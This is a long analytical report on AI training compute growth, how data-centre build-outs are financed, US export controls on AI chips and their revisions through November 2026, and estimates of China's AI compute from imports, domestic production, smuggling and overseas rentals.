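Some training steps have to happen in sequence, however many chips a lab has. A model processes each batch of data one layer at a time, and the computer must update the model's parameters before starting the next batch. Epoch AI calculated that each layer takes at least about 110 microseconds per batch, even when only eight neighbouring GPUs exchange results, and longer when many servers do.

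Larger batches reduce the number of training steps, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns. Epoch AI concluded that these delays would cap a nine-month run at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. If compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest training run would reach the bottom of that range around the end of 2030, so the limit hardly matters before then.

Spreading a training run over several sites means that no single local grid has to supply all the electricity, and it lets a company build in many places at once. Each site processes part of a batch. The sites then exchange and combine the changes they have calculated for the model's parameters, and start the next batch.

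Data centres can be far apart and still train a very large model together. In Epoch AI's example, a fibre loop of 11,000 kilometres connects data centres across the United States. Each update requires two trips around the loop, which take 0.11 seconds, so 240 million updates fit into 300 days. With batches of 60 million tokens, that would be enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The amount of data is a bigger problem. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, exchanging the updates through one fast network switch would take about 5 seconds per batch. That would limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about the level the fivefold trend would reach in January 2028. Larger runs would need many switches and fibres in parallel. Epoch AI expected links of 4 to 20 petabits (10¹⁵ bits) a second to be achievable by 2030, which would allow runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

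These links would cost little compared with the chips, but a fault or a slow connection at one site can leave all the others waiting. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra at several data centres and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, but there is little public evidence of how much efficiency they lost.

If multi-site training works well, a lab's total capacity matters more than its largest site. OpenAI's plans might give it 12 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2027, which would power Blackwell chips equivalent to about 14 million H100s. Half of those chips could complete the 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP run in about 57 days using 8-bit numbers.

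### How long labs can outgrow the rest of the industry

The leading labs' compute has grown faster than the world's total. This can continue only while other users still have a share to give up, as Josh You argues in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

He starts from what the labs used at the end of 2025. The industry had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but if installing chips takes three months, only about 16 million were running. The table uses the slightly later estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

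| Lab | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| Total | 6.1 million | – | 38% |

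If installation takes six months, only 12 million chips were running, which raises the five labs' share to about half. The rest of the world's chips do other jobs, such as choosing what people see on social media, running open-weight models (which anyone can download), generating images and serving Google's cloud customers.

The next step compares growth rates. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. You supposes that two labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, together have 20% of the world's compute and keep growing fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. Their share then grows by a third each year:

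share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

The share doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. If the world's stock kept growing at its more recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, the share would grow 1.54-fold a year and reach 80% in a little over three years from the end of 2025, early in 2029.

After that, the labs can grow no faster than the world's supply of chips. Keeping up fourfold growth would mean quadrupling the supply of new computing power each year. With price-performance improving 1.49-fold a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold (4 ÷ 1.49). You starts from spending of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which would become $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030. The 2030 figure is close to a fifth of the world's current economic output. He concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth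 dramatically. He does not expect progress to stop otherwise, since even constant spending would keep adding chips, and the chips would keep improving.

The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to a lab's total compute, and a single training run uses only part of that. OpenAI could have trained Grok 4 in about eight days with its full capacity at the end of 2025. A lab could therefore keep increasing the compute used in the largest training run for some time by using more of its chips for one run. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and inference each take about a third of the power used for AI, so a lab that did this would have to run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers.

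### Who pays for the build-out

Most of the money comes from Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, often called the hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates that they held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. According to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, their capital spending rose from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025, and will be about $777 billion in 2026. S&P Global (2026) reports that analysts expect the five to account for 52% of capital spending by companies in the S&P 500 by 2028, up from 13% in 2020.

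This spending is growing much faster than the cash to pay for it. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the five companies' capital spending had grown about 70% a year since early 2023, while their cash from operations had grown 23% a year. On those trends, spending would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending already did, Amazon's was about to, and Microsoft's would in 2028. TNW (2026) reports that Amazon had $1.2 billion of cash left after capital spending in the year to March, down from about $26 billion a year earlier.

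The hyperscalers are still profitable because they spread the cost of chips and buildings over several years in their accounts. But to keep increasing their spending, they have to use savings, borrow or sell shares. Alphabet recently raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash*.

Labs with much less cash have also found lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, which Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt. The other $4.5 billion is unprotected and will be repaid last, so it pays 8.5%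 interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google covers part of the risk. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the labs' growth.

The Bank of England is more worried about such arrangements. In its Financial Stability Report of 26 November 2026, it described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank expected the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. That is more than twice the 2025 total, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, and the Bank expects financing needs to rise again in 2027.

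The hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as leases and guarantees, already exceed $4 trillion. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) also reports that some private lenders have become choosier about AI projects. Falls in AI companies' share prices had so far had little effect on other markets. The Bank was assessing risks to the financial system, not forecasting chip purchases, but tighter lending would slow construction. Anthropic's deals closed before share prices fell in the autumn, so they are weaker evidence about credit in 2027.

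### The case from revenue

Borrowing on this scale makes sense if revenue keeps rising as it has. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew from $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Very few technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue have even doubled it in a year.

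You and Bye estimate that the whole generative AI market brings in close to $200 billion a year, about a quarter of the hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026. If that revenue tripled every year while capital spending grew 70%, revenue would match capital spending in about two and a half years. Investors don't need revenue to catch up that quickly, since chips and buildings last for several years, but sales also have to cover salaries, electricity and other costs.

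Growth already shows some signs of slowing. The two labs' revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again. You and Bye suggest the surge may have been a one-off, caused by AI agents becoming good enough at programming. TNW's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI's loss grew faster than its revenue in the second quarter, and that some corporate customers had moved work to cheaper Chinese models. Anthropic made its first profit in the same quarter.

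### Growth rates for 2027 to 2030

The table shows the effects of different levels of spending from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, assuming that chip price-performance keeps improving 1.49-fold a year and no chips are retired. The lower growth rate for the record run assumes that the leading labs' share of the world's compute stays the same, and the higher rate assumes that it quadruples over the four years, which multiplies the annual growth factor by about 1.4.

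| Spending on AI infrastructure | Growth of the world's stock per year | Growth of the record run per year |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to half its 2026 level and stays there | 1.5× | 1.5–2.1× |
| Levels off at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 | 1.9× | 1.9–2.6× |
| Keeps growing 70% a year | 2.5× | 2.5–3.5× |
| Grows 2.4-fold a year | 3.5× | 3.5–5× |

Financial analysts' forecasts point to roughly twofold growth. Vanguard reports a consensus forecast that hyperscaler spending will rise to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay roughly flat until 2030. The Information also describes capital as the main bottleneck and puts the investment needed by 2030 at almost $7 trillion. However, analysts' recent forecasts have been far too low. Their estimate for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to TNW.

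Epoch AI has argued for faster growth, though its researchers emphasize different risks. Its report *AI in 2030* argues that current trends in compute, investment and energy can continue until 2030. The most likely reasons it gives for a slowdown include a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy. In May 2026, Epoch AI researcher You argued that the recent growth of compute could not last unless the world economy changed fundamentally. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast falls between these views, at 3.0- to 3.8-fold growth from Grok 4.

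The best-supported estimate is that training compute will grow about three- to fourfold a year over 2027 to 2030 as a whole. This assumes that spending keeps rising quickly and that labs devote a larger share of their chips to the biggest runs. Growth could stay near fivefold until 2028, since much of the capacity for those runs is already under construction. Sustaining that pace until 2030 would take trillions of dollars a year that nobody has yet committed. If investors pull back, twofold growth is more likely. Over four years, that would multiply the compute used in the largest run by 16, compared with 81 to 256 at three- to fourfold growth and 625 at fivefold.

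## Why do these trends lead governments to control chips, and what do the rules restrict?

If leading labs need several times as much compute every year, a country that cannot buy new chips falls further and further behind. This is the main strategic argument for chip controls. The United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. It has rewritten the rules repeatedly, sometimes to close a gap that buyers had found and sometimes to allow more sales.

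### The argument for controls

Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), gives a clear version of the case. He runs Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, though he denies that the controls are a way to avoid competition. He was writing just after DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model that led many people to conclude the controls had failed. The argument has four steps:

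1. More compute makes models more capable.
2. Compute comes from physical chips, which a government can count and withhold.
3. Few companies can make these chips.
4. The compute needed for a leading model rises so fast that a country's existing chips soon become too few.

Amodei expected that building AI that outperforms almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and that this would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips. If China got them too, he argued, both countries would have powerful AI, and China might put more of its effort into military uses. If China did not get them, the United States and its allies would have at least a temporary lead, which might last because AI can help build better AI. American companies now have chips on that scale. Colossus 2 alone has the equivalent of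 1.5 million H100s.

### Does capability still depend on compute?

Amodei illustrates the link between compute and capability by supposing that a model costing $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, one costing $10 million solves 40%, and one costing $100 million solves 60%. Better methods and chips lower these costs. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year. In his view, labs spend the savings on more capable models, so they want at least as many chips as before.

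Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects that progress depends less and less on computing power. Labs also improve their models with more efficient algorithms and better ways of running them, and DeepSeek produced a very good model cheaply despite the controls. GPT-5 supports this objection, since it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks and probably took less compute to train.

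But better methods also help the lab that has more chips. Suppose one lab has ten times as much compute as another, and both become four times as efficient each year. The smaller lab will reach the larger one's present level in about 20 months (log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.7 years) without any new chips. By then the larger lab will have advanced too, and it will still have ten times as much compute. Chip controls can therefore preserve a lead, but they can only delay when another country reaches a particular capability, which is a serious limitation if the aim is to keep a dangerous capability from a rival permanently.

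Chatham House also argues that countries gain from AI by adopting it quickly and widely, often with small models. This only partly weakens the case for controlling chips, because serving millions of users also takes many chips.

### Can governments withhold chips?

Chips are much harder to hide than training data. A million H100s need about 1.45 gigawatts for their computing equipment alone, and at the per-chip price of the first 100,000-chip cluster, they and their data centres would cost around $55 billion. Amodei argues that traders can hide $1 billion of business but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. He doesn't think the controls were designed to stop a few tens of thousands of chips.

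Chatham House replies that smuggling is reportedly widespread and growing, with Malaysia and Singapore among the alleged transit points. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but they can't show who sold the chips inside or who is using them. A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country, so only data crosses China's border. The second step of the argument is therefore sound for chips but weaker for computing power, and much of the later rule-making has tried to address that difference.

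### Can only a few companies make them?

The supply chain is very concentrated. TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia and most of its rivals, three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. The US can also restrict chips made abroad, because its foreign direct product rule can require a US licence for a chip if its maker used American software or equipment.

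This gives Washington a lot of power, but it relies on its allies' cooperation. Chatham House complains that frequent changes in US policy make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. A more basic objection is that China can make its own chips, and some critics think the controls encourage it to do so faster. Amodei expected Chinese chips to remain uncompetitive for some time. Huawei's newest chips are still well behind Nvidia's, but they exceed the performance threshold the United States set in 2022.

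### How quickly does an old stock become too small?

Suppose a country has just enough chips to complete a record-sized training run in 100 days, and then gets no more. If the record grows fivefold each year, matching it will take 500 days after one year and 2,500 days after two. Runs longer than about nine months are rarely worthwhile, so the country will lose the ability to match the record after about seven months. If the record only doubles each year, the country will lose that ability after 17 months.

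So the argument still holds if growth slows, but the effect comes later. The assumption that the country gets no more chips is less realistic, because China makes, smuggles and rents some chips and can buy others legally. A country also doesn't need to match the largest run to have a very good model, as many models since GPT-4 have shown. The fourth step does support the claim that a country whose supply grows more slowly than the leader's will have a shrinking share of the compute.

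The US government's own reasons are more directly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes the rules, cites nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, military planning and mass surveillance in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It says the rules cover all of China because China deliberately combines its civilian and military research, so exporters can't easily tell where a chip will end up.

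### How the rules measure a chip

The October 2022 rule controlled a chip if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of speed that later rules call total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak speed (trillions of operations per second) × bit length of the numbers

Multiplying by bit length stops a chipmaker from changing the score by quoting a different number format. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion with 8-bit numbers. If the formats give different scores, the highest one counts. Exporters must use the chip's speed for ordinary calculations, not the higher speed advertised for "sparse" data, where the chip can skip many of the zeros.

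| Chip | First available | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Multiple of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 1.04 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | 148 at 16 bits | 2,368 | 0.5 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 13,500 at 4 bits | 54,000 | 11 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2026 | 1,000 at 8 bits | 8,000 | 1.7 |

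The line fell just below the A100, Nvidia's main AI chip until 2022. The B300's score is somewhat inflated because it is calculated using 4-bit numbers, which are mostly useful for inference. With 8-bit numbers, it scores between 36,000 and 40,000, depending on the version. TPP also doesn't account for memory. The H200 has the same score as the H100, but its memory is over 40% faster, which makes it considerably better at running large models.

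### Closing the first gaps, 2022 to 2024

The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could comply by making chips that met just one. It made versions of the A100 and H100 for China, called the A800 and H800, with the same processing speed but slower links between chips (400 gigabytes a second). The H800 kept the H100's full TPP of 15,832, and Chinese labs bought it legally for about a year.

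In October 2023 the government dropped the condition about links. According to Export Compliance Daily, the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to cover chips below the 2022 limits that were still useful for training advanced AI. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough on its own. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes the new second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have bought many small chips, each below the line, and combined them. The rule covered:

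- chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more
- under lighter terms for some destinations, chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92
- under the same lighter terms, chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92

Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is just over 1% below the 2,400 limit. The chip measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9, also below 3.2. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing speed but faster memory, so it is poor for training but good for inference. Amodei thought the government should ban it.

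To restrict purchases through other countries, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the licence requirement to dozens of countries where the bureau saw a risk of chips being passed on to China. It also covered companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia, wherever those companies operate. Officials would normally refuse these companies a licence.

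In December 2024 the government added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. This rule targeted chips that China makes for itself. Chinese factories could not yet make enough of the memory these chips need, so the rule limits how many China can make, whatever their TPP. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aims as delaying China's progress in advanced AI and holding back its chip industry.

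### Reversals, 2025 and early 2026

By the end of 2024, Chinese companies were getting much of their computing power abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis described them renting from American cloud companies and using new data centres in Malaysia. The Biden administration responded in its last days, in January 2025, with the AI diffusion rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that the rule would have required licences worldwide, with easy terms for 18 close partners and limits on the number of chips for many other countries. It would also have controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed models.

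Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025. That month, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments.

US policy on the H20 changed twice in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, citing the risk that buyers would use it in supercomputers. In July it agreed to grant licences, and in August President Trump said Nvidia would hand over 15% of the revenue. Officials who supported the sales argued that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

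The government went further in January 2026. Until then, the default was to refuse a licence for any controlled chip going to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The exporter must show that sales to China won't delay orders from American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.

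The rule also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the number shipped for use in the United States. If American customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could seek licences to sell up to 500,000 to China. Together, those chips would have about a third of Colossus 2's computing capacity. The government can still refuse any licence application.

Officials still refuse licences by default for sending H200s to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement applied to these subsidiaries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) notes that dropping the diffusion rule had made it unclear whether the requirement applied. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for an H200 in Beijing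 than for one at a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.

### How a fixed line ages

The controls become stricter every year without any new rule, because the TPP threshold has stayed at 4,800 since 2022 while the best chips have become more powerful. When the government set the threshold, the H100 was 3.3 times as powerful as the best chip a Chinese company could buy without a licence under the TPP test. The B300 is 11 times as powerful as a chip at the threshold, and Nvidia's Rubin, which is equivalent to nearly nine H100s, is about 30 times as powerful. From the A100 to the B300, the highest TPP grew about 1.6-fold a year, or 1.5-fold excluding 4-bit arithmetic.

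A buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Matching one B300's peak speed takes about 23 H20s and far more electricity and networking. The cost gap also widens as the best chips improve. If the best and permitted chips start with equal price-performance, but only the best chips improve, by 1.49-fold a year, the restricted buyer will pay about five times as much as a buyer of the best chips for the same computing speed after four years (1.49⁴ ≈ 4.9).

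A performance threshold alone does not limit how many chips a company uses or for how long, and labs have increased their training compute mainly by using more chips for longer. Under the 2023 rule, a Chinese company with enough money could buy as many H20s as Nvidia would sell it. The 50% cap of January 2026 directly limits the number of chips sold, but it applies to a much better chip.

An export threshold also becomes less useful once the restricted country's own chips exceed it. Huawei's Ascend 950 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000, about half that of an H100, so refusing to sell China a chip with a TPP of 5,000 no longer keeps it from having chips that powerful. China is then limited by how many such chips its factories can make and by the quality of their memory, network links and software.

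Supporters of chip sales to China argue that an export limit set below the performance of Huawei's best chips gives Huawei the Chinese market. Opponents reply that China is short of chips of every kind, so each imported chip adds to its total. The opponents are right as long as Huawei can sell everything it makes. If Huawei had unsold chips, imports would mostly replace Huawei's chips instead of adding to the total.

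### The November 2026 rule on renting

Even a perfectly enforced ban on shipping chips to China would still let Chinese companies rent computing power abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened, partly because data centres there could sell computing power to Chinese companies.

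The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give companies from China, other embargoed countries or Macau access to a large amount of computing power. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

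Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total of 12 million TPP at one data centre, or across several that work together as one. Dividing by each chip's TPP shows how small that is:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 4,992 ≈ 2,400 A100s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 H100s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 220 B300s

The computing equipment for 760 H100s needs about 1.1 megawatts, and Colossus 2 has nearly 2,000 times that power capacity. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 16-bit numbers. That is close to what Google used to train PaLM in 2022, and the estimate for Grok 4 is around 190 times higher. Pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on these chips would take just over a year. The threshold is also low enough to cover large inference services.

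This threshold will also become outdated. It takes fewer chips to reach with each new generation, and it shrinks relative to the largest training runs. But better methods will let a lab train more capable models with 760 H100s. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that would need 6,800 H100s today will need 760 in two years.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter reports the sale. It gives chip factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip designed by a company in a restricted country is not a controlled AI chip. It formally repeals the diffusion rule, which never took effect in practice, but it also addresses chips in third countries, as that rule did. It does some of what Chatham House recommended in April, when it called for checks on who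 uses powerful AI systems through the cloud.

The rule has several gaps. ChinaTalk points out that it does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. Data centres also do not need a licence for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products that users see. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, uses many chips for this and also trains large AI models. An inspector would have to work out which task a rented chip was doing, and a chip can switch between the two in minutes.

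The rule's legal basis is also open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The agency had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power. It now says the 2023 rule always covered some of these rentals, so data centres that followed its earlier advice may have broken the law.

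Enforcement is the largest unknown. The agency will decide applications case by case and has not published the factors it will weigh. It expects only about a hundred more applications a year. ChinaTalk considers the rule a strong tool but is unsure whether the Commerce Department will enforce it. A week after the rule came out, President Trump pressured Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang as chief executive. Huang had stepped down during a scandal over espionage and chip diversion.

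## How much computing power does China have, and from where?

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025, so China's share was around 14%. Estimates of China's total for late 2026 run from 4.6 million to about 6 million. But the world's stock has grown faster, so China's share is now probably 9–12%.

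ChinaTalk estimated four sources separately and added them up:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |

ChinaTalk also estimated how much compute Chinese companies need to train their models and serve their users. This came to about 2.8 million as well, but the method involves more guesswork, so the close match is probably partly luck.

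Official Chinese figures offer another check on the number of chips inside the country. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives 788 EFLOPS for June 2025, or 788 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, equal to about 800,000 H100s. A Chinese government speech, pointed out by a ChinaTalk reader, gives 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025. If that figure uses the same number format, it equals 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million, which excludes rentals.

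### Estimates for late 2026

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and expected 8.8 million in 2027, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports. Its estimate included about 1 million rented chips, nearly the same as ChinaTalk's in April. Almost all the difference between the two totals is in chips inside China, which number 3.6 million in the institute's estimate and 1.8 million in ChinaTalk's. Huawei's 2026 output could explain about 0.7 million of that difference. The rest would have to come from other Chinese chipmakers, imports, smuggling and different assumptions.

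In a model ChinaTalk built in November, rented chips make up about a fifth of China's supply. The same article says Chinese companies rent roughly the equivalent of 1.12 million H200s, which implies a total Chinese supply equivalent to nearly 6 million. If the world's stock has grown 2.6-fold since the end of 2025, it is now about 50 million.

Much of China's compute is of little use for training a leading AI system because the chips are too weak or sit in small clusters. In its new model, ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, a third of what Chinese labs can use for such training. That implies a total of around 3.6 million. For comparison, Anthropic alone was using about 1.2 million at the end of 2025.

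### Legal imports, and the H200s that mostly did not arrive

Legal imports are the easiest part to estimate, since the sellers are public companies and their filings show roughly how much they sold to China. Before 2026 the main purchases were:

| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
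| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 22,000 |

The A100 figure is the least certain, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and China's share is hard to separate. Nearly half the total comes from the H20, and measuring it in H100-equivalents understates its usefulness for inference.

The decision to allow H200 sales could have greatly changed these totals. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire at the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would have given it more computing power that year than its own industry could make annually until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had split the chips equally, each would have received 750,000, or half the present capacity of Colossus 2.

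The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that Chinese buyers sought 3.4 million H200s and AMD MI325Xs between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the US government approved 879,000. Far fewer were delivered, and Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that no H200s had arrived by May and very few by July.

Sales picked up in the autumn. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October, from the H200 and other chips of the same generation. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would cover just under 100,000 chips, so most of those in Hong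 Kong can't have been part of that quarter's sales.

Those 600,000 chips would add two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei makes in 2026. Beijing has held them back because it wants companies to buy Chinese chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia said on 17 November it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China.

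### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's stock at the time. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would have made up most of the AI compute inside China.

Epoch AI combined two estimates. One started from indictments and news reports, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Epoch AI reduced this number to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up, assuming that investigators and journalists had detected only about a quarter of the trade. This gave 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

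The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Reporters had counted dozens of sellers, who each sold between a few hundred and many thousands of chips a year. Epoch AI added an allowance for chips that never pass through such sellers and estimated 700,000 chips in total, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

ChinaTalk's median for the same period is about a third lower, at 452,000. The two estimates differ less in the number of chips (378,000 against 466,000) than in the types of chip. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s.

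Neither number is stable. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when prosecutors published a single large case. The assumed detection rate matters even more. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, and the same evidence implies eight times as much smuggling at 10% as at 80%.

### Chips rented abroad

Rented capacity is even harder to estimate, because cloud companies don't disclose how much of it serves Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's April estimate used ranges for known data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia, and a multiplier for unknown ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* instead sets upper and lower bounds. Chinese companies could in principle be renting up to 9 million H100-equivalents of the world's compute that American labs do not use. The lower bound of 670,000 is based on reported deals and is probably closer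 to the truth.

Most of the known overseas capacity is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data to estimate that sites with probable Chinese tenants, in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor have 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants, so they must average more than 200,000 H100-equivalents each.

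This growth is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's own totals. If Chinese companies rent 1.2 million now and 700,000 of that opened during 2026, they were renting only about half a million at the start of the year. Either the April figure of just over a million was too high, or the new model leaves out some of the capacity in Johor.

ChinaTalk has also changed its view of rented chips. In April it doubted that Chinese labs could use them for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data back and forth. A reader objected that distance from China shouldn't matter much when all the training chips are together in Malaysia. The objection looks right, since even training across widely separated sites is feasible. By November ChinaTalk was treating rented clusters as a main source of compute for frontier training, partly because they are much larger than most clusters of Chinese chips.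 It cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Blackwell chips, which Chinese labs can get only by renting or smuggling, in six leading models from four of those labs.

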